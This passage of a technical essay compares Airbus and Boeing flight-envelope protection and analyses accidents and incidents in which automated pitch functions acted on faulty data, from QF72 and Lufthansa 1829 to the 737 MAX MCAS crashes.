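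The 777 was harder to fly precisely. In landing configuration, the abrupt pull lost more height than the smooth one, although the simulator had predicted the opposite. In one run a pilot pulled the nose up to 30° and set off the stick shaker. The aircraft gained 900 feet, slowed to 105 knots and then stopped climbing with the engines at full thrust. The A330's pilots also reached high pitch angles, but they only had to hold the stick back while the computers controlled the angle of attack.

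Rogers concludes that the tests showed no distinct advantage for either kind of limit in raw performance, but that pilots got quicker and more consistent results in the A330. His team still preferred Boeing's soft limits, which he calls a subjective judgement based on the possibility of situations the designers had not foreseen. The evidence for either kind of limit is thin, because the committee flew few runs, the pilots knew when they would have to pull, and the aircraft flew at different weights and speeds. The pilots who flew the A330 all had A320 experience, while none of the team had a 777 rating, which may have skewed the results in the Airbus's favor.

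Before the tests, no US operator followed Airbus's full-back-stick procedure, because none thought it prudent. The tests led United Airlines to change its procedure. FAA (2014) later suggested that pilots may feel freer to use full stick when they know a limiter will protect the structure. That fits Airbus's claim that pilots hesitate when they have to guard the limits themselves.

### The proposed override button

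Rogers proposed combining the two designs. A full pull would give the maximum protected performance, as on an Airbus, and a button on the stick would let the pilot go further. He suggested to Evans that one press could raise the limit from 2.5 to 3 g and a second press to 3.5 g. His report also suggested varying the limit with weight, speed and balance, and having the 777's computers recognise an aggressive pull and deliver the best available performance.

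Lauber objected that another half g could take a pilot from the edge of a stall into a full stall. Airlines would also have to train pilots to use the button, and they had no data to base the training on. Few airline pilots ever experience close to 2.5 g. Lauber compared the limits to anti-skid brakes, which stop an aircraft better than a pilot can. Rogers replied that a pilot can switch the anti-skid off.

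A designer could address the stall objection by raising the load-factor limit and leaving the angle-of-attack protection in place. At the speeds where the extra g is available, the wing is well short of its stall angle at 2.5 g. The training objection is harder to answer, because the button would help only a pilot who recognised a rare situation and found the button within about a second.

US regulators have not chosen between the two approaches. According to the FAA's 2014 notice, there is no regulatory or safety reason to prohibit a load-factor limiter. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2017) for another airliner do not require a limiter or cap its limit. But if a manufacturer sets the limit beyond the structural design load, the control should have a very obvious feel that deters the pilot from exceeding that load by accident. By that standard, the rising force on the 777's column is the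 right kind of cue, though Rogers wanted a clearer one at 2.5 g.

### The accident record

Airbus wrote in 2023 that loss-of-control accidents had fallen by 89% for the latest generations of airliners with flight envelope protection. In newer figures on Airbus' *Accident Rates* page, the 89% refers to accidents that destroyed the aircraft, and fatal accidents fell by 91%. Both figures compare "generation 4" aircraft with "generation 3", which has electronic displays but mostly conventional controls.

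Generation 4 includes the 777 and 787 as well as Airbus's fly-by-wire types, so the comparison cannot show that hard limits are safer than soft ones. According to Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), Airbus aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025, so the generation 4 figure mostly reflects aircraft with hard limits. No generation 4 aircraft, including Boeing's, had a fatal loss-of-control accident in the decade to 2025. That record leaves out the Air India 787 that crashed in June 2025 after losing thrust, because investigators had not yet classified the cause.

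More than flight controls changed between the generations. Airbus's averages run from 1958 to 2025, so the generation 3 figure includes accidents from the 1980s, when the whole industry was less safe. Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture. Fatal runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, fell by 60% between the two generations. Flight envelope protection does little to prevent these, so the fall is a crude measure of the effect of other improvements. If those improvements also cut loss-of-control accidents by 60%, 40 of every 100 would have remained. The actual figure is 9, so protection would account for the drop from 40 to 9, or nearly 80%. This estimate is loose, particularly because Airbus attributes part of the drop in runway excursions to other technology on the newer aircraft, but it suggests that the protections had a large effect.

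Individual aircraft types have had too few accidents for a comparison between them to settle the argument over hard and soft limits. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists four 777s and six A330s destroyed in accidents through 2025, with deaths in two of the accidents for each type. It lists no 787s, again excluding the Air India crash. These totals cover every cause, and one of the fatal A330 losses was the Atlantic accident, which happened in alternate law, after the stall protection had gone. With only two fatal accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.2 to 7, so either type could be several times safer than the other and still have the same count.

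The record therefore supports Airbus's claim that protection reduces loss of control, though probably by less than 89%. It does not support the stronger claim that the pilot should be unable to override it. Boeing's argument that designers cannot foresee every situation is sound, and extra g could physically save an aircraft in a steep dive or close to a mountain. But neither Rogers nor Evans identifies a fly-by-wire airliner that hit the ground because of a 2.5 g cap, or one that a pilot saved by pulling past a soft limit.

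## Hard limits acting on false or misleading data

Airbus's angle-of-attack protection has caused more trouble in service than its 2.5 g cap. In 2001 it held an A320's nose down during a landing. In 2008 and 2014 it pitched two airliners down at high altitude because the computers had the wrong angle of attack, although neither aircraft was about to stall. Bad data can also remove the protection, as it did on Air France flight 447 in 2009.

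### A gust on landing at Bilbao

On the night of 7 February 2001, an Iberia A320 was seconds from landing at Bilbao when it met windshear, a sharp change of wind over a short distance. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reported that an updraft caught the aircraft at 200 feet and the crew lowered the nose to compensate. At 50 feet a downdraft hit it, the airspeed fell, and a sink-rate warning sounded.

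The crew applied full thrust to abandon the landing, and both pilots pulled back on their sidesticks. According to Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, the protection reduced the nose-up elevator command, and the aircraft hit the runway descending at about 1,200 feet per minute. The nose gear collapsed and the aircraft slid for about 1,000 metres. SKYbrary's summary, *A320, Bilbao Spain, 2001*, reports that 25 of the 143 people on board were injured during the evacuation, one of them seriously.

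The Spanish investigators, as quoted by Aviation Safety Network, blamed the protection, which had prevented the flare when gusts, windshear and both pilots' stick movements combined in a way "not considered in the design". Their official cause did not include a sensor fault. A vertical gust changes the direction of the air meeting the wing, so the angle of attack really does jump, but a brief jump is different from a steady approach to the stall.

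The Bilbao accident clearly illustrates the design error Rogers had warned about two years earlier, though with a soft limit the pilots might have stalled just above the runway. According to FlightGlobal, the accident showed that the control law was oversensitive to sudden changes in angle of attack combined with rapid stick movements, and Airbus planned to modify it a second time. The change later became mandatory. In the Hudson River ditching eight years after Bilbao, the protection's damping term also weakened the pilot's nose-up command in the flare.

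### One faulty unit out of three

An A330 carries three air data inertial reference units. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* explains that the air data part of each unit calculates airspeed, altitude and angle of attack from outside sensors, while the inertial part measures acceleration and position. Having three units lets the flight control computers vote on the readings, most simply by taking the median, or middle value. If the three angles of attack are 2.1°, 2.2° and 50°, the median is 2.2° and the false reading has no effect.

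On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of the units supplying its flight data began to produce intermittent false values. Two minutes later, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), the flight control computers responded to false spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down. The load factor reached −0.8 g, which pushes an unbelted passenger towards the ceiling with four-fifths of their weight. A weaker pitch-down followed. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. The crew returned the aircraft to level flight, declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia 47 minutes after the second pitch-down.

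A median would have ignored one bad unit whatever its output, so the A330's computers must have processed the readings differently. The ATSB's findings, quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, trace the failure to several spikes from one unit, 1.2 seconds apart. The interval suggests a time filter that responds to a sudden jump by holding the last good value for a fixed time, then accepting the next reading. A spike that arrives just as the time runs out would get through.

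This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, so flight tests would have been very unlikely to find it. Airbus redesigned the algorithm, and ATSB (2011) reports that false data from any single unit can no longer affect it.

### Two wrong vanes that agree

Voting also fails when two of the three readings are wrong in the same way. On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, took off from Bilbao for Munich in the rain. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, the reading from vane 1 stuck at 4.2° eight minutes after departure, and the reading from vane 2 stuck at 4.6° a minute later.

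The protection engages at an angle called alpha prot, which falls as the Mach number rises. The A321 was climbing and speeding up, and by the top of the climb alpha prot was 0.3° below the stuck readings, according to SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*. If alpha prot had stayed the same, neither reading would have triggered the protection.

The example below uses the stuck readings from the incident. Alpha prot is 3.9°, which is 0.3° below the lower stuck reading. The other readings are invented for an aircraft whose true angle of attack is about 2.5°.

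| Condition | Vane 1 | Vane 2 | Vane 3 | Median | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vanes working | 2.4° | 2.5° | 2.6° | 2.5° | Off |
| Vane 1 stuck | 4.2° | 2.5° | 2.6° | 2.6° | Off |
| Vanes 1 and 2 stuck | 4.2° | 4.6° | 2.6° | 4.2° | On |

A computer that also discards the reading furthest from the median would then drop vane 3, the only correct one, leaving two wrong readings that nearly match. This happened on the A321, where the elevator aileron computers (ELACs) rejected vane 3's readings because they differed from those of the other two vanes. The fault display also showed the crew a message that pointed to vane 3.

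Voting works well against unrelated faults. If each vane jams on one flight in 100,000, two unrelated jams will coincide on about three flights in ten billion. But if one jam in a hundred has a cause that also jams a neighbouring vane, a double jam will happen on about three flights in ten million, a thousand times as often.

Water can be a shared cause of this kind. According to Flight Safety Foundation's account of the A320 lost near Perpignan in 2008, water got into two of the vanes when the aircraft was rinsed three days before the flight. The water froze at about 32,000 feet and both vanes stopped moving. Once the aircraft slowed, those vanes would have read too low, which can keep the protection from detecting an approaching stall. MCAS took its reading from a single vane, so it had no other reading to compare it with.

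### A nose-down command that did not stop

The protection lowers the nose until the measured angle of attack falls, so if the reading is frozen, the nose-down command continues. The descent can also raise the Mach number, which lowers alpha prot further and prolongs the command. According to an official warning quoted in the pilots' forum thread *OEB Alpha Prot*, even full back stick could not stop it in the worst case. If alpha max, the highest angle of attack the stick can command, drops below the stuck reading, a full pull still commands a lower angle than the vanes indicate, and the nose keeps dropping.

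On the Lufthansa flight, the nose went down when the autopilot disconnected at the top of the climb. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet in about a minute. The captain took over and found he could hold level flight with the stick about two-thirds of the way back.

According to AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014*, the crew told maintenance staff on the ground that they had to pull constantly, that the trim was not working and that they could not engage the autopilot. On the staff's advice, they switched off the air data reference (ADR) fed by vane 3. This had no effect because the ELACs were already not using its data, and the crew switched it back on.

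Twelve minutes later the ground staff wrote that vanes 1 and 2 seemed frozen, and suggested switching off ADRs 1 and 2 if the problem continued. According to Germany's accident investigator, the BFU, they added at 08:57 that switching off ADR 2 alone might be enough. The crew switched off ADR 2 at 08:59. The pilot no longer had to hold the stick back, and the automatic trim and autopilot worked again. The captain had first noticed something odd on his speed display at 08:03.

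### Switching off sensors as an override

The crew had no switch for the protection itself, so they removed the data it needed by switching off ADR 2. The ELACs had already rejected ADR 3, which left them with one source and nothing to compare it with. The ELACs then reverted to alternate law, which turned off the protection.

EASA (2012) had already published an official procedure for this in a flight-manual page for the A320 family. If the alpha prot strip on the speed scale moves rapidly by more than 30 knots during a turn or a change of pitch, the vanes may be blocked. The crew should then level off at a safe altitude, keep one ADR on and switch off the other two. They do not need to know which vanes have jammed, because a single ADR cannot keep the protection active.

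The procedure's purpose was hard to understand from its wording. In the forum thread *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes* (2012), one user quoted the instruction to switch off two air data references (ADRs) and asked what it was for. Another explained that this puts the flight controls into alternate law, which stops the false protection.

It would also leave the crew without the autopilot, the flight directors (the steering cues on the display) and automatic thrust for the rest of the flight. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* explains that these functions originally needed two consistent airspeed sources. The Lufthansa crew switched off only one ADR, which probably explains why their autopilot came back.

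In a 777, a pilot can override the stall protection by pulling harder, and can restore it by letting go. In the A321, the crew had to diagnose a sensor fault while holding the stick back, and then give up the protection to stop the false command. The pilots did eventually override the system, but this is a poor method for any emergency that leaves less time than theirs did, because a minute of uncommanded descent close to the ground would have been fatal.

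Five weeks after the incident, the FAA issued an emergency directive meant to ensure that crews had a procedure to counter the nose-down command (FAA, 2015). A written procedure can replace most of an hour's diagnosis with a few switch movements, but only if the crew recognise the symptom.

### Air France 447 and the loss of protection

Airbus's computers can also drop the protection without any action by the crew. This happened on 1 June 2009 to Air France flight 447, the A330 lost over the Atlantic with 228 people on board. Ice in the airspeed probes had put the aircraft into alternate law, so no limit stopped the co-pilot's long nose-up commands. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

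No automatic function worked against the pilots in this accident, and the aircraft was in alternate law, the same control law that rescued the Lufthansa flight. The Lufthansa crew chose that law, with a warning from the ground about what would change. The Air France aircraft switched to it automatically, at the same moment as the crew lost their autopilot and reliable airspeed.

The two events show opposite risks. A computer that keeps enforcing limits based on doubtful data can push a healthy aircraft into a dive, but one that stops enforcing them leaves the crew unprotected when the cockpit is most confusing. Airbus has tried to reduce this conflict by adding data sources that do not share the same weakness. One is a backup speed that the computers calculate mainly from angle of attack, load factor and weight, in effect solving the lift equation for speed. It is accurate to within 15 knots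 and needs no airspeed probe. On upgraded aircraft, the autopilot can stay engaged with only one working ADR, because the backup speed provides a check on that ADR.

Airbus has also added a pitch-angle limit to alternate law. The limit is higher while the pilot holds the stick back than when the stick is at neutral. Both values vary with altitude and apply only with flaps and slats retracted. This should delay a stall if a pilot keeps pulling back, but it is a weaker safeguard than the full protection. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) reported that 20% of the A320 fleet had this limit, but that no A330, the type lost in 2009, had it.

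### JetBlue 1230 and the A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down on its own at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's account, reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). The autopilot stayed engaged and levelled the aircraft after four or five seconds, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The French investigation bureau's preliminary notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, says the event probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to the other. ELAC 2 was the cause, according to JetBlue's service report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, and mechanics replaced it.

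A month later Airbus recalled the software. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) said that one type of ELAC hardware was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could put more load on the aircraft than its structure could bear. Airlines had to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight, which took about three working hours. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the change when it was published.

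Radiation can corrupt a computer's data by flipping a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. If a computer stores an angle of 4° as binary 00100, flipping the leftmost digit gives 10100, which is 20. Daniels, a software safety engineer, reviewed the case in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (May 2026). He explains that designers usually guard against such errors by running the same calculation in three channels and voting. Voting works against these errors because a particle normally strikes only one channel, whereas freezing water can jam two vanes at once. Software can also keep three copies of critical data, as Daniels's team did on the A380's landing gear system. He suspects that L104 contained a new function that the other channels did not check and that lacked triple copies, but he calls this a guess.

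The official findings remain preliminary. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, issued on 8 July 2026, still calls the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". According to Wise's *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (2026), the NTSB had not published a final report by early August.

On this evidence, JetBlue 1230 was a computer fault rather than an envelope-protection event. The aircraft was flying normally, and no official document records it approaching a limit or a protection engaging. Wise instead writes that the computer calculated a falsely high angle of attack without any bad sensor data and lowered the nose in response. Neither the NTSB nor EASA has said this, and elsewhere in the article Wise describes the false condition as a rapid climb. If this account is right, the protection pushed the nose down, but the error began inside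 the computer, so voting among the vanes could not have caught it.

The fault is connected to envelope protection through the software. According to Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024), Airbus developed L104 to keep more of the protections working after system failures, and L104 also introduced the pitch limit in alternate law. The recalled aircraft lost that limit when they returned to L103+.

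## How MCAS moved the stabiliser against the crews

MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX could be triggered by a false reading from one vane, whereas the protection on Lufthansa's A321 pushed the nose down only after two vanes had jammed. MCAS responded to the reading by moving the stabiliser, and it could do so again each time the pilot corrected it. The crew of Lion Air flight 043 met the fault on 28 October 2018 and stopped MCAS with a pair of switches. The same switches were available to the crews of Lion Air 610, which crashed the next morning in the same aircraft, and Ethiopian Airlines 302, which crashed in March 2019.

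### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, the engine casings produce lift ahead of the centre of gravity, which pushes the nose up. A pilot pulling towards the stall would therefore have felt the column grow lighter.

Certification rules don't allow the column force needed for each extra bit of load factor to fall so low that a pilot could easily pull too far. On a 777, the computers could have made the column heavier. The 737 still has cables to the elevator, so Boeing instead used MCAS to trim the nose down while the pilot was pulling, which meant the pilot had to pull harder to reach the same angle of attack. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle like the previous 737, so that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

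MCAS was meant to change how the column felt in a rare manoeuvre, but it did so by moving the stabiliser, the most powerful pitch control on the aircraft.

### The original logic

KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, investigated the Lion Air accident. Its final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), describes how MCAS worked when Boeing delivered the aircraft:

1. MCAS could act only with the flaps fully retracted and the autopilot off.
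2. It started when the angle of attack passed a threshold that varied with Mach number.
3. It moved the stabiliser nose-down at the faster of the 737's two trim rates, by an amount that depended on the angle of attack and the Mach number.
4. Once the angle of attack fell below a second threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
5. If the pilot pressed the electric trim switch on the control wheel, MCAS stopped. Five seconds later it reset, and if the measured angle was still high, it started again.

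Because the vane always read too high, the measured angle never fell far enough for MCAS to return the stabiliser. The designers of the restart also assumed that pilots would use the trim switch to fully rebalance the aircraft.

The MAX has two angle-of-attack vanes, one on each side of the nose, and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on any flight, and it used the vane on its own side. The left computer ran MCAS on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. MCAS didn't compare the two vanes' readings, although the aircraft had both. When KNKT's team simulated a false reading from the right vane with the left computer running MCAS, they expected no false MCAS activation.

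Boeing also had to disable an older safeguard. On other 737s, pulling the column back opens a switch that stops the stabiliser from trimming nose-down, so a pilot who pulls against runaway trim also stops it. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing changed the switching module on the first officer's side so that pulling back no longer cut off the trim while MCAS was active.

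Two cutout switches sit behind the thrust levers. Moving either one removes power from the trim motor, which stops MCAS and also disables the pilots' own electric trim. The crew must then turn a trim wheel by hand.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

In 2012 Boeing assessed MCAS with a maximum stabiliser movement of 0.6° per activation. In March 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5° at low Mach numbers, falling to 0.65° at high ones, to improve the aircraft's behaviour in low-speed stalls. A larger limit makes sense at low speed because the air exerts less force on the tail. At a given height, halving the speed cuts the force to a quarter, and 0.65° is roughly a quarter of 2.5°.

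But Mach number is a poor measure of that force when height changes. An aircraft flying at 300 knots at 5,000 feet has a Mach number of only about 0.5, but because the air is dense there, the force on a given stabiliser angle is about 40% greater than in a normal cruise at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.79. Lion Air 610 flew low and at about 300 knots, and its three longest nose-down trim movements were between 2.0° and 2.3°. By this rough estimate, each of them changed the aircraft's balance more than four times as much as the largest movement Boeing allowed in a fast cruise. Boeing's safety assessment of the larger movement depended on its assumptions about pilots.

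### Ten seconds down, twelve and a half back

The cockpit indicator shows stabiliser position in units of one degree, from 0 at full nose-down to 17.1. With the flaps up, the pilot's trim switch moves the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS does. In one exchange on Lion Air 610's flight recorder, MCAS ran for 6 seconds and moved the trim from 6.19 to 4.67 units, or about 0.25 units per second. The captain then held his switch for a total of 8 seconds and brought the trim back to 6.27, or 0.2 units per second.

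At those rates, a full 2.5° movement takes 10 seconds and the pilot needs 12.5 seconds to undo it. With the original 0.6° limit, those times would be 2.4 and 3 seconds. A pilot who let each activation finish would have to press the switch for 12.5 of every 27.5 seconds to stay level.

A pilot can do better by interrupting MCAS early, but must still hold the switch for a quarter longer than MCAS ran. Over one cycle, the trim changes by

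0.2 × (seconds of pilot trim) − 0.25 × (seconds of MCAS)

A short press of the trim switch is the worst response, because it recovers only a fraction of a unit and resets MCAS, which can then move the stabiliser by another 2.5 units. According to KNKT's description of the logic, MCAS would have activated only once if the pilot had never touched the switch.

### Lion Air 043

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left vane because of earlier speed and altitude faults, but the replacement read 21° too high. KNKT's tests point to a possible cause at the American workshop that had overhauled the replacement. A test instrument there had a "relative" mode that subtracts a fixed angle from the one it displays. A technician who left it in that mode could set the sensor wrongly and still see figures that looked correct.

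Each vane contains two angle sensors, one feeding the stall warning and the other feeding the computers that run MCAS. The tests showed that this mistake could shift both sensors' readings by the same amount, so comparing them would not have revealed it. The installation test in Denpasar should have found it. KNKT's team later tried the maintenance manual's alternative test on a vane with a deliberate 33° error, and the readings fell well outside the limits.

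Flight 043 left for Jakarta that evening with another Lion Air first officer travelling as a passenger in the cockpit's spare seat. The stick shaker on the captain's side started at lift-off and ran for about 96 minutes. His speed and altitude displays disagreed with the first officer's, because the computers use angle of attack to correct speed and altitude. The captain compared the two sets, decided his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. He then confirmed this by checking both sets against the standby instrument.

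As the captain reached for the checklist book, the extra pilot warned him that the aircraft was diving. The first officer complained that the column was heavy, and the captain told him to retrim. After three automatic nose-down trim movements, the first officer could barely hold the column back. The captain saw the stabiliser moving without any input from the crew, treated it as runaway trim and cut power to the trim motor with the cutout switches. A few minutes later he turned the power back on, and the nose-down trim resumed almost at once. He cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

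KNKT credits the extra pilot with noticing the dive and the captain with the diagnosis. The extra pilot's attention mattered because the captain and first officer both had other work at that moment. It also helped that the captain was no longer flying, so he could watch the trim while the first officer reported how the column felt.

None of that reached the next crew in a usable form. The captain wrote up the speed, altitude and feel-pressure warnings but didn't mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches to the engineers. In a separate safety report, he wrote that the speed trim was "running to the wrong direction". Speed trim is an older 737 function that also moves the stabiliser by itself, most often in take-off and climb. He described the symptom well and attributed it to the only function he knew of that could cause it, since neither the flight manual nor his training had mentioned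 MCAS.

### Lion Air 610

The aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning with 189 people on board and the captain flying. The left vane again read about 21° higher than the right, at one point 18° against −3°. The stick shaker began as the nose wheel lifted, followed by warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

An "AOA DISAGREE" warning should also have appeared. Boeing had intended it to be standard on the MAX, but the display software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Lion Air was not among the roughly 20% of airlines that had bought the gauge. Boeing had found the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020.

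About two minutes after take-off, the flaps were fully retracted. The stabiliser trimmed nose-down for about 10 seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units, and the aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again. MCAS could not operate with the flaps out, so the crew had stopped it without knowing. Apart from one 8-second movement while the flaps were extending, the automatic trim then moved only in bursts of one or two seconds.

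The crew did not know why extending the flaps had worked, so they had no reason to leave them out. About two minutes later they retracted the flaps, with no discussion on the voice recorder, and MCAS started as soon as the flaps were fully in.

For the next five minutes the captain countered MCAS with the trim switch. KNKT's timeline lists 21 MCAS activations in that period, about one every 15 seconds. They lasted about 96 seconds in total. At 0.25 units per second, that is 24 units of nose-down trim, more than the stabiliser's entire range. The crew pressed nose-up trim for about 122 seconds, which recovers about the same amount. The stabiliser was moving for roughly two thirds of the time.

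Meanwhile the first officer searched for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which took him over a minute to find, and then read it aloud between calls from air traffic control. The checklist was a reasonable choice given the warnings, but it didn't deal with the trim. KNKT notes that the crew of flight 610 never identified the problem as a runaway stabiliser. The captain's skill with the trim switch may have helped to hide it, because he kept trimming away the heavy column load that had led the crew of flight 043 to the cause.

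At 23:30:48 UTC he asked the first officer to take over. The transcript excerpts contain no warning about the trim. The table covers the last 65 seconds of the flight-data recording.

| Seconds before the recording ended | Trim input | Trim afterwards (units) | First officer's pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | First officer, nose-up, 3 s | 5.4 | |
| 54 | Automatic, nose-down, 8 s | 3.4 | |
| 46 | First officer, nose-up, 1 s | 3.5 | |
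| 39 | MCAS, nose-down, 3 s | | |
| 37 | First officer, nose-up, 1 s | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 35 | First officer, nose-up, 4 s | 3.4 | |
| 27 | MCAS, nose-down, 8 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 18 | First officer, nose-up, 2 s | 1.3 | |
| 11 | MCAS, nose-down, 4 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |
| 8 | First officer, nose-up, 2 s | | |
| 1 | MCAS, nose-down, until the end | | |

Once the nose-down movements began, the first officer trimmed nose-up for 10 seconds against more than 20 seconds of automatic nose-down trim. He was pulling very hard on the control column. In certification tests, an aircraft may require a pull of no more than 75 pounds for a short two-handed effort, or 10 pounds for a long one. He told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was asking the controller for a clear block of altitude, replied that it was OK. Eight seconds before the recording stopped, the aircraft was descending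 at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

KNKT's team later flew the same conditions in Boeing's engineering simulator. The pilots could control the aircraft as long as they countered MCAS with the trim switch, and the runaway-stabiliser procedure solved the problem. With short presses of the switch like those on the accident flight, they could not hold altitude however hard they pulled on the column. After two full MCAS activations without any correction, one participant called the column "too heavy". Unlike the Lion Air crew, these pilots knew what was coming, so the trials show that the override worked mechanically but are weak evidence of how likely a surprised crew was to use it.

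### Ethiopian 302

After the Lion Air accident, Boeing and the FAA directed MAX crews to the runaway-stabiliser procedure, in which they use the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi. Shortly afterwards, its left vane read 74.5° while the right one read 15.3°. The left stick shaker started and continued until near the end of the flight.

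KNKT's summary of the preliminary Ethiopian findings lists four automatic nose-down trim commands after the autopilot disconnected. The crew used their electric trim against MCAS, then went through the runaway-stabiliser checklist and moved the switches to cutout. The same action had saved flight 043. It stopped the motor, and one of the four commands produced no movement. But the stabiliser was still out of position, and the crew found that trimming by hand did not work.

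The trim wheel can become too heavy to turn because pulling the column back puts a load on the stabiliser that opposes the wheel. The stabiliser pivots near its rear edge, and to trim the nose up the crew must drive its front edge down. At the same time, they are holding the column back to stop the aircraft diving, which raises the elevator. The air then pushes down on the elevator, behind the pivot, and twists the stabiliser's front edge up, against the trim wheel. The further out of trim the aircraft is, the harder the pilots have to pull and the heavier the wheel becomes.

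The trim wheel gets harder to turn as speed increases, because the air load on the stabiliser rises with the square of the speed. Going from 250 to 350 knots nearly doubles the load, and an aircraft trimmed nose-down tends to accelerate. Pilots can reduce the load by relaxing their pull on the column while they turn the wheel, but then the nose drops, and flight 302 was too low for that. The crew restored electrical power to the stabiliser trim, and MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again. The aircraft hit the ground at high speed, killing all 157 people on board, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

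The official cause of the Ethiopian crash is disputed. The final report by Ethiopia's EAIB, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), attributes the crash to "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs from MCAS, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. NTSB (2023) objected that the report paid too little attention to human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some participants in the investigation thought pilot performance played a greater part in the accident than the report allowed.

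Better flying may have saved the aircraft. If the crew had kept the speed down and trimmed back to neutral before cutting power to the electric trim, the trim wheel would have been much easier to turn, or they would not have needed to turn it. But a safeguard that works only if the crew has already flown well through the failure is weak. This crew did use the cutout switches, and then could not move the stabiliser.

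### Four ways to stop it

MCAS was similar in purpose to Boeing's soft limits, because it was meant to make a pilot pull harder near the stall, but it fits neither the soft nor the hard type. In a 777, the extra force fades as the aircraft moves away from the limit. MCAS produced the extra force by moving the stabiliser, so the force remained when an activation ended, and the next activation could add to it.

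Pulling harder did not stop the trim, so MCAS felt to the crew more like a hard limit. An Airbus limit holds the aircraft at a fixed angle of attack, but MCAS had no target angle. If the vane gave a false reading, MCAS could keep moving the stabiliser until it reached its stop. The A321's crew could at least hold level flight with the stick while they looked for the fault.

The 737 pilots had four ways to act against MCAS, and each had a serious drawback.

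| Action | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the column | Raised the nose against the trim | Did not stop MCAS, and the force grew with each uncorrected movement |
| Press the trim switch | Stopped and reversed the movement | MCAS could restart five seconds later |
| Extend the flaps | Kept MCAS from operating | Crews had no reason to connect the flaps with the trim |
| Use the cutout switches | Stopped MCAS for as long as the power stayed off | Also disabled electric trim, and left the stabiliser where it was |

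In principle, the pilot could always override MCAS, as KNKT's simulator trials and flight 043 confirm. The two accidents show that an available override can still fail a competent crew. The captain of flight 610 overrode MCAS 21 times, but each override lasted only a few seconds. The crew of flight 302 switched MCAS off too late for the trim wheel to help, and MCAS trimmed nose-down again once they restored the power.

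How well an override works depends partly on what the function has already done to the aircraft. During the A340's climb over the Atlantic, a light push on the stick would have cancelled the protection at any point. Overriding MCAS became harder with every cycle the crew left uncorrected, so a pilot who took a minute to understand the problem faced heavier control forces than one who took ten seconds. The crew of flight 043 acted after MCAS had moved the stabiliser three times.

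The pilots also had to recognise MCAS before they could choose the right action, and its signs were ambiguous. The trim wheels turn whenever the stabiliser moves, but 737 pilots are used to seeing speed trim turn them. In the simulator, KNKT's team found that MCAS with the flaps up behaved much like speed trim with the flaps down, and ran at the same rate. The stick shaker and the speed warnings were much more noticeable, and they pointed to a different checklist. Boeing has since changed MCAS. It now acts only when both vanes agree and only once in response to a false reading, and the pilot can always overcome it with the column.

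## What Boeing assumed about pilots, and how MCAS was redesigned

Boeing's engineers assessed the possibility that MCAS would trim the nose down when it shouldn't. They accepted it because they expected pilots to recognise the movement and counter it within about four seconds. That figure matches federal guidelines, according to the Democratic majority of the US House Transportation Committee (2020), which investigated the MAX. On Lion Air 043, Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302, the first unwanted movement ran for nine or ten seconds. Pressing the trim switch stops MCAS at once, so the pilots flying cannot have pressed it in that time.

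### How Boeing rated an unwanted activation

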